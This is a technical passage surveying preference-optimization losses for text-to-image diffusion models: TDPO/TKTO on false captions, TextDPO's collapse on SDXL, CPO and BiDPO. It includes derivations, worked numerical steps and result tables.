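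Standardizing each score can also exaggerate meaningless differences. If four images look almost equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation gives their small differences in look as much influence as a real difference in alignment. A related problem arises when every image in a group fails. Tian and colleagues found that with hard editing instructions, all the candidates failed and received nearly equal rewards, so GRPO had little training signal. Before reinforcement learning, they added a training stage in which the model learns to describe the edited image in words, so that more of its attempts would be worth comparing.

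## Learning from two captions for one image

Text-level training can start with captioned images and add a false caption to each one for comparison. Xian and colleagues call this Text Preference Optimization (TPO) and built two versions. TDPO uses both captions in a DPO loss. TKTO labels each caption good or bad on its own, as KTO does with outputs.

Their main argument is that changing a few words in a sentence is much easier than obtaining two comparable images and a judgement between them. They add that comparisons of one generator's images may be of little use for its successor, so developers may have to collect them again.

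### Writing the false caption

The true caption comes from the dataset, and Xian and colleagues assume that it describes its image accurately. A language model then edits it under one of four principles. An invented caption, "three trees beside a stone cottage on a sunny morning", shows what each does:

| Principle | What changes | Edited caption |
|---|---|---|
| Content | which objects are present, and how many | "five trees beside a stone cottage on a sunny morning" |
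| Attributes | material, texture or style | "three trees beside a wooden cottage on a sunny morning" |
| Space | position, pose or movement | "three trees behind a stone cottage on a sunny morning" |
| Context | background, weather, lighting or setting | "three trees beside a stone cottage on a snowy morning" |

The editor was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google. Its instructions were to change a single element using one of twelve specific strategies, such as adding an object or changing the weather, and to avoid colour changes, which the paper treats as trivial. Excluding colour is surprising because generators often put a colour on the wrong object, and colour swaps are a standard edit in other work on caption pairs.

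The paper isn't consistent about how different the two captions should be. According to the main text, the edited caption should describe a visibly different image, but Gemini is instructed to write a caption with a different meaning whose image would be hard to tell from the original. Gemini also receives only the text, so it could add a bird that is in the picture but missing from the caption, or follow the "textual detail" strategy and insert an adjective that happens to be true. Both captions would then fit the image, and the label would be wrong. Xian and colleagues list unnatural and unfaithful edits among their limitations, but they give no figure for how common they are.

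Training a generator on false captions predates TPO. In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 109,000 captioned photographs. They made false captions by swapping words of the same kind, so that "Men keep watch on a herd of goats" became "Goats keep watch on a herd of men". They trained the model to lower its denoising error under the true caption and raise it, up to a limit, under the false one. This made the model better at matching images with captions, which was their goal, and they report that its generated images also followed prompts more closely.

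In *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) obtained false captions without editing any, by using those of the other images in the same training batch. Their loss measures how well the generator's denoising error identifies each image's true caption among those in the batch. They froze the generator and trained fewer than a million new parameters, a set of learned vectors placed in front of the text features.

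The results on Stable Diffusion 3 were uneven. On GenEval, accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for two objects and from 0.55 to 0.68 for putting colours on the right objects, but counting accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.29. Captions of unrelated photographs rarely differ only in a number, so this training teaches the generator little about counting. That would explain why counting didn't improve, but not why its accuracy fell by nearly half. The images also moved further from the statistics of real photographs, with FID (a distance for which lower is better) rising from 31.59 to 36.21. FID also worsened slightly on SDXL but improved on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

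### Deriving the loss

Because $Z(c)$ doesn't cancel between two different captions, Xian and colleagues reverse the roles and treat the caption as the thing chosen. Let $r(c,x)$ be the reward of caption $c$ for a fixed image $x$, with $c^w$ the true caption and $c^l$ the edited one. Bradley-Terry then gives

$$P(c^w \succ c^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(c^w,x) - r(c^l,x)\big)$$

Now imagine a model that writes captions for images, with probabilities $p(c\mid x)$, and suppose that developers train it to earn a high reward while staying near a reference captioner. The best solution has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with captions and images exchanged:

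$$r(c,x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(c\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

This time the awkward term depends only on the image. But an image generator provides $p(x\mid c)$, the probability of an image given a caption, and the formula needs the reverse. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is how often the caption occurs, and $p(x)$ is the probability of the image averaged over all captions. Applying the rule to both models gives

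$$r(c,x) = \beta\left[\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \log\frac{p^*(c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)} - \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Xian and colleagues assume that the frequency of a caption does not depend on the model, which makes the second term in the brackets vanish. This is reasonable because a generator takes its captions as given, and training changes only the images it produces for them. The assumption doesn't require the true and edited captions to be equally common. An edited caption may be a sentence that nobody has ever written, but the ratio compares the frequency of that same sentence under two models, so it still equals one.

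The frequency of the image is different. Training does change $p(x)$, so the third term is not zero. It is, however, the same for both captions, and so is $\log Z(x)$. Subtracting one caption's reward from the other's removes both terms. With the generator in training written in place of $p^*$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c^w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c^w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c^l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c^l)}\right)\right]$$

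As in Diffusion-DPO, the implicit reward $s_\theta(x,c)$, computed from denoising errors, then takes the place of the probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}TDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,w_t\,\big[s_\theta(x,c^w) - s_\theta(x,c^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $w_t$ is a weight for the timestep. The generator sees the same noisy image twice, once with each caption. The TextDPO loss of Liu and colleagues is the same formula. The version that Xian and colleagues actually ran also caps the error on the edited caption, because without a cap the image quality fell after several hundred steps.

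Everything that depends on the image alone cancels, but anything that depends on the caption alone remains. In this dataset, the true caption always comes from the original source and the false one always comes from Gemini. If Gemini's edits have a recognizable style, the generator can therefore lower the loss by denoising badly whenever a caption has that style, whatever the image shows. The paper has no test that would rule out this shortcut, although a generator that had learned only this shortcut would be unlikely to produce better images.

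### One training step in numbers

Take a single image, a single draw of noise and a multiplier $\beta w_t$ of 500. The errors below are invented.

| Caption | Reference model's error | Trained generator's error | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.100 | 0.099 | +0.001 |
| Edited | 0.102 | 0.104 | −0.002 |

The margin is 0.001 − (−0.002) = 0.003. Multiplying it by 500 gives 1.5, the input to the logistic function, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.20, down from its starting value of 0.69.

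The margin excludes the 0.002 by which the reference model already favoured the true caption. This step is good because the generator now denoises the image better under that caption, but two thirds of the margin comes from denoising it worse under the other one.

With a multiplier of 500, this margin reduces the weight on the pair's update from 0.50 to 0.18. Xian and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5,000. With the timestep weight of 0.5 that is common in Diffusion-DPO, the multiplier would be 2,500, and the same margin would reduce the weight to about 0.0006. The pair would almost stop affecting training early on, as in Diffusion-DPO.

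### What a shared image removes

Krojer and colleagues found a reason to compare captions for a single image when they used Stable Diffusion to match images with captions. Choosing the caption with the lowest denoising error for a given image worked well, but choosing the image with the lowest error for a given caption did no better than guessing. The error depends mostly on how easy an image is to denoise, so a plain, familiar scene gets a low error with almost any caption. They solved the problem by subtracting the model's error on the same image without a caption.

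Diffusion-DPO makes this kind of correction by subtracting the reference model's error on each image. But the two images still differ in other ways that annotators or scorers may have noticed. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *CPO*, using generators that follow a control signal, such as a depth map or a stick figure showing a person's pose. To make pairs, they generated 20 images for each prompt and kept the ones that followed the signal best and worst. They also required the winner to score at least 0.2 higher on ImageReward, which eliminated around half the pairs. In one of the remaining pairs, the winner followed the pose better but had a round blemish on the back of a motorcycle, so training on that pair would also teach the generator to prefer the blemish.

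Their alternative keeps one image and compares two control signals. The true signal belongs to the image. To get the false signal, they generate one new image from the true signal and measure the signal in that new image. The measured signal is always slightly off. The loss starts from the same formula as TDPO, with control signals in place of captions. Lyu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that it varies less from sample to sample than the Diffusion-DPO loss. Compared with the previous best method, errors fell by 70–80% for human poses, by more than 10% for segmentation maps and by 2–5% for edges and depth, when measured against the best that the signal detectors can achieve on real images.

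These gains carry over to captions only in part. A depth map specifies every region of the image, while a caption may mention only three things in it. Lyu and colleagues also changed the loss by removing the large multiplier from the update and limiting how far apart the two errors can move, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the shared image.

### Scoring captions one at a time

TKTO has no pair. It takes an image with one caption and a label $\omega$, which is +1 for a true caption and −1 for an edited one, and raises the average of

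$$v = \sigma\big(\omega\,[\beta s_\theta(x,c) - z_0]\big)$$

As in KTO, the baseline $z_0$ is a batch average that cannot fall below zero.

TDPO's loss relies on a term that cancels when one caption's reward is subtracted from another's, which can't happen with only one caption. According to the derivation, a caption's reward includes this term, $-\beta\log[p_\theta(x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)]$, but TKTO leaves it out. Ethayarajh and colleagues accepted a similar mismatch in the original KTO, where the implicit reward of the best possible model differs from the true reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount is fixed, whereas the term missing from TKTO changes as the generator trains. The baseline corrects for changes shared by the whole batch, but not for changes specific to one image.

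In the worked step, with $z_0$ at zero, TKTO gives the true caption a value of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the edited caption a value of $\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.73. If the generator's error had been 0.001 higher under both captions, at 0.100 and 0.105, the margin would still be 0.003 and the TDPO loss would still be 0.20. But in TKTO the true caption's value would fall to 0.50, where it began, and the edited caption's would rise to 0.82.

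So TKTO mixes whether the caption fits the image with whether the generator has become better at the image in general. This is a flaw in terms of the derivation, but it might help a little in practice, because TKTO penalizes a generator that gets worse at an image under its true caption, provided the baseline stays fixed. This was not enough to make training stable, and Xian and colleagues capped the error on edited captions in TKTO as well.

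### The experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Xian and colleagues trained in two stages and updated only the denoising network. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the ordinary noise-prediction loss for 17,500 steps, using 256 images per step. The images came from HPSD, a public set of captioned synthetic images whose size they give as a million pairs in one place and over 780,000 in another. They then continued from that model with TDPO or TKTO on the first 100,000 pairs, in batches of 16 and at a tenth of the first stage's learning rate. They used two A100 GPUs.

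HPSD contains one image per caption, so Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO had no image pairs to train on. For these baselines, Xian and colleagues gave the edited caption to the model from the first stage and used the image it generated as the losing image. All four methods therefore relied on the same edits, but differed in whether the loss used the false caption itself or an image generated from it.

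The table shows the share of prompts for which each model's image scored higher than the image from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts come from the HPDv2 test set (400 prompts), PartiPrompts (over 1,600), Pick-a-Pic (500) and Open Image Preferences (500), a collection of requests from users of online platforms.

| Prompts and scorer | First stage only | Diffusion-DPO | TDPO | Diffusion-KTO | TKTO |
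|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, CLIP | 52.0% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 55.8% |
| PartiPrompts, CLIP | 52.4% | 54.1% | 57.3% | 52.6% | 57.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic, CLIP | 50.8% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Open Image Preferences, CLIP | 53.6% | 57.2% | 58.2% | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| HPDv2, ImageReward | 76.0% | 70.0% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| PartiPrompts, ImageReward | 73.8% | 64.9% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 77.3% |
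| Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward | 72.8% | 68.6% | 82.6% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| Open Image Preferences, ImageReward | 77.6% | 73.2% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

Results on PickScore and HPSv2 were similar. Across the four scorers and four prompt sets, TDPO beat Diffusion-DPO in all 16 comparisons, and TKTO beat Diffusion-KTO in 14, with both losses on PickScore.

Averaged over the four sets, the first-stage model (first column) won 75% of comparisons with the original model by ImageReward, and TDPO raised this to 82%. Roughly three quarters of TDPO's lead over the original model therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning on better images. By CLIP, the scorer closest to a test of whether image and text match, the averages were 52% and 57%, so about two thirds of the lead came from the caption pairs. This would be expected if caption pairs mainly teach the generator to follow text. However, the CLIP gains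 are the smallest in absolute terms, and the comparison used no human raters and no test such as GenEval, so it does not show whether the trained models count or place objects more accurately.

Diffusion-DPO looks weak here, probably in part because of its losing images. By HPSv2, it ended 10 to 17 points below the first-stage model it started from. When Xian and colleagues made the losing images with the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead, the HPSv2 win rate on the HPDv2 prompts rose from 59.0% to 76.5%, but the CLIP win rate fell from 54.8% to 49.0%. A version without edited captions, in which the losing image was a poorer one made from the true caption, had an HPSv2 win rate of 54.8%. The result depends heavily on how one makes the losing image, a choice TDPO avoids. TDPO had a higher ImageReward win rate than every version of the baselines on all four sets.

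Caption pairs may teach more than text matching. A scorer of visual appeal also gave TDPO's images a higher win rate than the first-stage model's on Open Image Preferences (70.6% versus 58.8%). Some of this gain may come from the second stage's continued training on attractive images. The second stage may also act like classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the difference between the noise predicted with and without the prompt during image generation. Guidance tends to make images cleaner as well as more faithful to the prompt, and training that pushes apart the predictions for a true and a false caption could have a similar effect. A run with the same number of extra steps of ordinary fine-tuning would help to separate these explanations.

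### Which edits matter

To find out what each kind of edit contributes, Xian and colleagues trained again with one principle left out at a time. These are win rates on PartiPrompts:

| Edits used | TDPO: PickScore | TDPO: CLIP | TDPO: HPSv2 | TKTO: PickScore | TKTO: CLIP | TKTO: HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 74.6% | 57.3% | 70.2% | 73.6% | 57.3% | 70.6% |
| Without content | 75.2% | 55.6% | 67.4% | 74.9% | 56.1% | 69.0% |
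| Without attributes | 74.3% | 56.3% | 71.6% | 72.4% | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Without space | 76.4% | 56.4% | 70.4% | 74.4% | 57.0% | 72.8% |
| Without context | 73.6% | 57.1% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 56.1% | 67.6% |

Removing content edits lowered the CLIP win rate for both methods, but TKTO did slightly better without spatial edits. The paper's explanation for the TKTO result is that captions often don't state the viewpoint, so "left" and "right" are ambiguous and an edit that swaps them teaches the model little.

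With about 1,600 prompts, however, chance can move a win rate by about a point, and most of the differences in the table are not much larger. Without context edits, which change the weather or lighting, TKTO lost 4.4 points on PickScore and 3.0 on HPSv2, while TDPO barely changed. The paper doesn't discuss TKTO's drop on PickScore, the largest difference in the table. If context edits were that valuable, both methods should have done worse without them, so this drop may also be due to chance in a single training run.

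The number of edits made no consistent difference either. Xian and colleagues applied one, two or three edits to each caption, choosing the principle at random each time. Some scores rose with more edits and others fell. More edits make a caption more certain to be false but also easier to reject, and these effects could offset each other.

Xian and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen text encoder may limit what the model can learn from any of these edits. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP performs close to chance when two captions contain the same words in a different arrangement. If the encoder represents two captions almost identically, the denoising network has little information for telling them apart.

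### Caption preference and image scores

Xian and colleagues looked for a link between what a model learns from captions and whether it generates images that preference scorers rate highly. For each model, they took the denoising error under the edited caption minus the error under the true one, without a reference model. A larger difference means the model fits the true caption better than the edited one. They computed this difference at the middle timestep, with three draws of noise for each image, and plotted it against the models' preference scores.

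The main text reports a clear positive correlation, but the appendix twice calls it negative. "Negative" seems to be a slip, because the appendix also says that models with a larger error on the false caption, relative to the true one, receive higher preference scores, which is a positive correlation.

Even with the sign settled, the plot is weak evidence. It has only a handful of points, one for each model, and TDPO and TKTO are trained to raise the quantity on the horizontal axis, so they would appear far to the right whatever had made their images better. The appendix also shows pairs of images in which people chose the one that matched the prompt, such as a picture with the two requested portals over a picture with one. These examples don't show how much prompt-following affects people's choices.

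### DALL-E 3 images and the choice of checkpoints

The "free lunch" in the paper's title is better alignment without anyone labelling image pairs, and the second stage uses no such labels. However, the images in HPSD came from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator much stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both stages train the older model to reproduce a better model's pictures, and the high win rates from the first stage alone show how much this helps. A developer who already works with one of the best generators has no stronger model to copy. A second run, on Pick-a-Pic, trained only on images that people had preferred, so it still depended on human choices.

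Human judgement also influenced the choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model used in the final test. Xian and colleagues generated images for 500 HPSD prompts with each checkpoint, computed four evaluation metrics and kept the checkpoint with the highest scores. The final comparison used the same kinds of metrics on other prompts. The preference scorers among these metrics were trained on human comparisons, so human labels influenced the stopping point of training, although none entered the loss. Choosing checkpoints this way raises the reported win rates. If Xian and colleagues chose the baselines' checkpoints in the same way, the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the win rates themselves, though a method whose quality varies more during training gains more from the selection.

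## Why training on caption pairs alone can ruin the generator

Two groups trained generators on caption pairs with nearly the same loss and got opposite results. Xian and colleagues reported gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but when Liu and colleagues trained SDXL with TextDPO alone, the model lost most of its ability to draw what a prompt describes. All scores below are out of 100.

| Test | SDXL | SDXL after TextDPO |
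|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, overall | 43.57 | 13.48 |
| GenEval, overall | 53.29 | 4.71 |
| DPG-Bench, overall | 73.38 | 23.98 |
| GenEval, one object | 95 | 13 |
| T2I-CompBench, number of objects | 50.08 | 6.13 |
| T2I-CompBench, positions | 21.23 | 0.26 |

The one-object prompts involve no counting or arrangement, so a score of 13 means the detector could rarely find the requested object. The images and true captions probably did not cause this failure, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset left all three overall scores within a point of where they started.

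### How the loss falls while the generator gets worse

The loss depends only on the difference between two changes in error. In this invented example, the multiplier $\beta w_t$ is again 500, but the generator has become worse under both captions.

| Caption | Reference model's error | Trained generator's error | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.100 | 0.110 | −0.010 |
| Edited | 0.102 | 0.125 | −0.023 |

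The margin is −0.010 − (−0.023) = 0.013. Multiplying it by 500 gives 6.5, so the loss is about 0.0015, close to its minimum. The weight on the pair's update is also about 0.0015, so the pair has almost stopped affecting training, and nothing in the loss repairs the damage.

Training can't easily raise the error under the edited caption without also raising it under the true caption. The same network makes both predictions from the same noisy image, the correct noise is the same in both cases, and the captions often differ by only a few words.

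Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, worked out when an update of this kind harms the preferred item. Let $g^w$ be the network's predicted noise minus the true noise for the preferred item, and $g^l$ the same for the rejected one. If the weights affect both predictions in the same way, a small update changes the preferred item's error roughly in proportion to

$$-\big(\|g^w\|^2 - \lambda\, g^w \cdot g^l\big)$$

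where $\lambda$ is the weight on the rejected item, equal to 1 in ordinary DPO. The preferred item gets worse whenever $\lambda\, g^w \cdot g^l$ is larger than $\|g^w\|^2$. This requires the two prediction errors to point in similar directions and the rejected item's error to be the larger.

Fu and colleagues studied image pairs, but the formula also applies to the caption example, where the error under the true caption rises if the cosine of the angle between the two prediction errors is above 0.94. At the reference model's errors, the threshold would have been 0.99. Training pushes the prediction under the edited caption directly away from the true noise, which lengthens the error without changing its direction, so the threshold should fall as training continues. This is an inference, since neither caption paper reports how the two errors changed during training.

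*DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on video generators, compared images with partly blurred copies and found that the copies had the larger error even in unblurred areas. DPO would therefore teach the model to get those areas wrong. With a caption pair, this can happen to almost the whole picture. If an edit changes "three trees" to "five trees", the cottage and the sky still fit the caption, but the loss raises the error on them too.

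### Preferred items that become less likely

Xian and colleagues blame their unstable training on variance from the negative term, the part of the loss that raises the error under the edited caption. They cite two studies of language models, *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues (2024) and *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* by Ren and Sutherland (2025). But the effect is more systematic than variance. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer toward zero, and lists eleven papers that report the same effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that the likelihoods of both kinds of answer dropped sharply on test data.

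Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups, including Pal and colleagues, point to pairs whose two answers are very similar. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains why similarity could matter. As the rejected answer's probability becomes small, the gradient on it grows much larger than the gradient on the preferred answer's probability. Because similar answers share many words, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's.

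Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely, most of that probability moves to whichever answer was most likely before, which may not be the preferred one.

The argument from similarity probably applies to caption pairs too, because the two captions in a pair are designed to differ only slightly. The squeezing effect is harder to transfer, because it relies on probabilities that must sum to one, and a denoising network doesn't output these. But squared error has no upper limit, and its gradient grows with the error, so only the logistic weight slows the push away from the correct noise.

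Diffusion models trained on image pairs have the same problem. Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and found that its errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise while the margin grew. With prolonged training, the images became oversaturated and had texture artifacts. *Reg-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem in video generation, where the trained model drifted from the reference model until it collapsed.

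Still, image pairs don't always do this much harm. In Fu and colleagues' main comparison, the Diffusion-DPO model scored above the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all five measures. A model can therefore improve modestly despite the same weakness in the loss, so something else must have made TextDPO's failure so severe.

### Limiting the negative term

Xian and colleagues set their cap on the edited caption's error at the reference model's error plus a constant, $\delta$. In terms of implicit rewards, the loss becomes

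$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta w_t\big[s_\theta(x,c^w) - \max\big(s_\theta(x,c^l),\, -\delta\big)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

With $\delta = 0.002$, the edited caption in the example counts as −0.002 instead of −0.023. The margin is then −0.010 − (−0.002) = −0.008, the input to the logistic function is −4, and the loss is about 4.0 instead of 0.0015.

Above the cap, the error under the edited caption has no gradient, so the update only lowers the error under the true caption, now with a weight of 0.98. The step is in effect ordinary fine-tuning on a correctly captioned image.

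The cap also limits how much the generator can lower the loss by getting worse under edited captions. If its error under the true caption stays at the reference level, the loss can't fall below 0.31, and any further reduction has to come from better denoising under the true caption. But the loss can still fall when the generator gets slightly worse under both captions. For example, raising its error by 0.0005 under the true caption and by 0.002 under the edited one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.39.

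Xian and colleagues publish no scores for uncapped training and don't give the value of $\delta$. Other successful methods that compare two inputs for one image also set limits. Krojer and colleagues bounded the error under the false caption, and Lyu and colleagues limited how far apart the errors under two control signals could move. This suggests that a limit helps, but the three methods also differ from TextDPO in other ways.

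One can also protect the preferred item directly. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty once the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Fu and colleagues instead shrink the rejected item's gradient by the factor

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

which they restrict to values between 0 and 1. They leave the gradient at full strength if the two errors don't point in similar directions. The constant $\mu$ is a safety allowance, because the formula ignores differences in how the network's weights affect the two predictions.

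Fu and colleagues compared these remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using their own implementation of DPO-Positive. The average ImageReward score was 0.17 with Diffusion-DPO, 0.37 with DPO-Positive and 0.62 with their safeguard, but plain fine-tuning on the preferred images reached 0.66. They set $\mu$ to 0.9, which leaves the rejected image with at most a tenth of the calculated limit, so much of the gain may come from moving closer to plain fine-tuning.

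The results on SDXL more strongly support keeping the rejected images. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.85, while Diffusion-DPO reached 1.02 and the safeguard 1.03. The safeguard added little to Diffusion-DPO on this measure.

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, fine-tune one copy of the generator on preferred images and another on rejected ones. Both copies use the ordinary loss, so neither is trained to raise any error. The difference between the two copies' predictions then steers the original generator while it makes an image.

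Other fixes are more general. In *PrefPI* (2026), where a diffusion model generates trajectories instead of pictures, Diffusion-DPO became much more stable after several changes, including limiting the size of each gradient and averaging the model's weights. The paper presents these changes together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

### Rejecting a caption by its wording

The data may be a second cause. In both experiments, the edited captions appear only as losers, so the network could have learned to reject them by their wording alone. This is an inference that neither paper tested.

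Liu and colleagues' dataset contains some possible cues. For pictures of two objects, they added edits that give both objects the same attribute, such as "A red ball and a red cube", so repeated attributes are probably more common in the losing captions than in the true ones. For colour edits, they told the editing model to choose the colour that contrasts most with those already in the image, which could make some colour names more common in edited captions.

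A network that had learned only these cues should still draw a single object correctly, because a one-object prompt has no repeated attribute. But the score on one-object prompts fell from 95 to 13, so the damage spread much further. This could happen if the error under edited captions could grow without limit and the same weights were used for all prompts.

Another explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that comparing texts alone lacks visual guidance for generation and doesn't supervise visual details. Taken literally, this is incomplete, because one of TextDPO's two terms trains the network to denoise an image under its correct caption, as ordinary fine-tuning does. But TextDPO never uses an image for which the edited caption would be correct. If such images are the missing visual guidance, their explanation is compatible with the shortcut.

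Their full method, BiDPO, supplies that image and applies the TextDPO loss twice, so each caption wins once and loses once. BiDPO improved SDXL. The paper gives one set of training settings and mentions no cap. If BiDPO and TextDPO shared those settings, neither the learning rate nor the missing cap was enough to ruin the model by itself. This makes the shortcut more plausible but doesn't prove it, because BiDPO also trains on the additional images.

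### What differs between the two experiments

| | Xian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
| Supervised stage before caption pairs | 17,500 steps | none described |
| Cap on the edited caption's error | yes | none described |
| Weights trained | the denoising network | small add-on matrices |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | about 0.00008 |
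| Pairs per step | 16 | 2,048 |
| $\beta$ | 5,000 | not stated |
| Version tested | checkpoint with the best scores | after 200 steps of training |

The learning rate was about 80 times higher in the experiment that failed. That ratio overstates the difference, because developers usually train small add-on matrices at higher rates than a full network. The amount of training may also matter. At 2,048 pairs per step, 200 steps cover about 410,000 pairs, or nearly eight passes through the 53,000 training examples. Without the cap, Xian and colleagues saw quality fall after several hundred steps of only 16 pairs each.

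That earlier failure occurred on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the low learning rate, so quality can fall without a larger model or a high rate. The supervised stage also doesn't seem to have prevented it, since Xian and colleagues describe that stage as part of their standard procedure. But they don't say how far quality fell, and a loss of sharpness would be a much smaller failure than a model that can't draw one object. Their choice of checkpoint could also have hidden a later decline.

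Neither paper varies these factors separately. Adding the cap to TextDPO on SDXL, with everything else unchanged, would show whether limiting the error prevents the collapse. It wouldn't show whether the wording of the captions mattered, because the cap also limits how much the network can gain from the shortcut. To test that, researchers could have the language model paraphrase the true captions too, so that its style no longer distinguishes the losing captions.

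## Losses that use two images and two captions together

In BiDPO (bimodal direct preference optimization), the full method of Liu and colleagues, each training example has an image $x_1$ with its caption $c_1$, and a second image $x_2$ with an edited caption $c_2$ that differs from $c_1$ in one detail.

### Caption margins and image margins

BiDPO applies the caption-preference loss once to each image:

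$$L_{\mathrm{BiDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(k\,[s(x_1,c_1)-s(x_1,c_2)]\big)+\log\sigma\big(k\,[s(x_2,c_2)-s(x_2,c_1)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the implicit reward, and $k$ combines $\beta$ with the timestep weight. The first term trains the generator to fit image 1 better under caption 1 than under caption 2. The second term does the reverse for image 2.

Neither term compares two images. Liu and colleagues argue that the image comparisons follow implicitly, because the loss favours both matching combinations and penalizes both mismatches. This is true of the total:

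$$[s(x_1,c_1)-s(x_1,c_2)]+[s(x_2,c_2)-s(x_2,c_1)] = [s(x_1,c_1)-s(x_2,c_1)]+[s(x_2,c_2)-s(x_1,c_2)]$$

The left side adds the two caption margins, and the right side adds the two image margins, one for each caption. Both sides contain the same four numbers with the same signs.

But an equal total does not make each comparison come out right. Suppose the implicit rewards are these:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
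|---|---|---|
| **Image 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Image 2** | 3 | 4 |

Each image scores 1 point higher with its own caption than with the other, so both caption comparisons are correct. Under caption 1, however, image 2 scores 3 and image 1 scores 1, so that image comparison is incorrect. The image margins are −2 under caption 1 and 4 under caption 2, which add up to 2, as do the caption margins.

Splitting the four rewards into parts shows which of them the loss controls:

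$$\begin{aligned} s(x_1,c_1)&=\mu+a+b+m & s(x_1,c_2)&=\mu+a-b-m\\ s(x_2,c_1)&=\mu-a+b-m & s(x_2,c_2)&=\mu-a-b+m\end{aligned}$$

The average is $\mu$. Image 1's advantage under either caption is $a$, caption 1's advantage for either image is $b$, and $m$ measures how much better the matching combinations do. The caption margins are $2(m+b)$ and $2(m-b)$, and the image margins are $2(m+a)$ and $2(m-a)$. Both caption comparisons are therefore right when $m > |b|$, and both image comparisons are right when $m > |a|$. In the example, $m$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0 and $a$ is −1.5.

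BiDPO's loss does not depend on $a$. This may do little harm, since a large $a$ only means that training improved the generator more on one image than on the other, perhaps because that image is simpler. To enforce the image preferences too, a developer could add the two image comparisons to the loss. This would need almost no extra computation because the four implicit rewards are already available.

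### Each caption wins once and loses once

In BiDPO, the edited caption is the rejected one for image 1 and the preferred one for image 2, so training does not reward the generator for rejecting a caption based on its wording alone.

Suppose the generator has learned only to reject the wording of caption 2, which lowers the implicit reward by 0.003 on both images. With a multiplier of 500, the input to the logistic function is 1.5 for image 1 and −1.5 for image 2. The losses are 0.20 and 1.70, a total of 1.90, compared with 1.39 at the start of training. A negative margin always raises the logistic loss more than an equal positive margin lowers it, so a preference based only on the caption raises the total. If $m$ is zero, the best value of $b$ is also zero.

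Even with this balance, the loss can fall while the generator gets worse at all four combinations, because the average $\mu$ cancels from both margins. The same can happen with caption pairs alone.

### Making the second image

Pairs that differ in one detail are an old idea in testing. *Winoground*, for example, has 400 contrasting text-image examples, according to *Progressive Compositionality in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), while several other sets alter the text and include no images. For training, Liu and colleagues needed far more, and they built a dataset called BiComp with 57,474 original images and 94,502 edited ones. The pipeline runs without human annotators:

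1. Collect 49,725 captions from existing datasets and generate two to four images for each with FLUX.1-dev.
2. Have the language model DeepSeek-V3 decide whether each caption is mainly about colour, shape, texture, position, action or number. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, lists the objects.
3. Find those objects in the image with the detector Grounding DINO and outline them with the segmentation model SAM2.
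4. Have the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B describe the outlined objects, and put its answers into a template to make a new caption. For captions about number, use the detector's count instead.
5. Have Qwen propose a different attribute or relation, write the edited caption from it, and change the picture to match with the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit.
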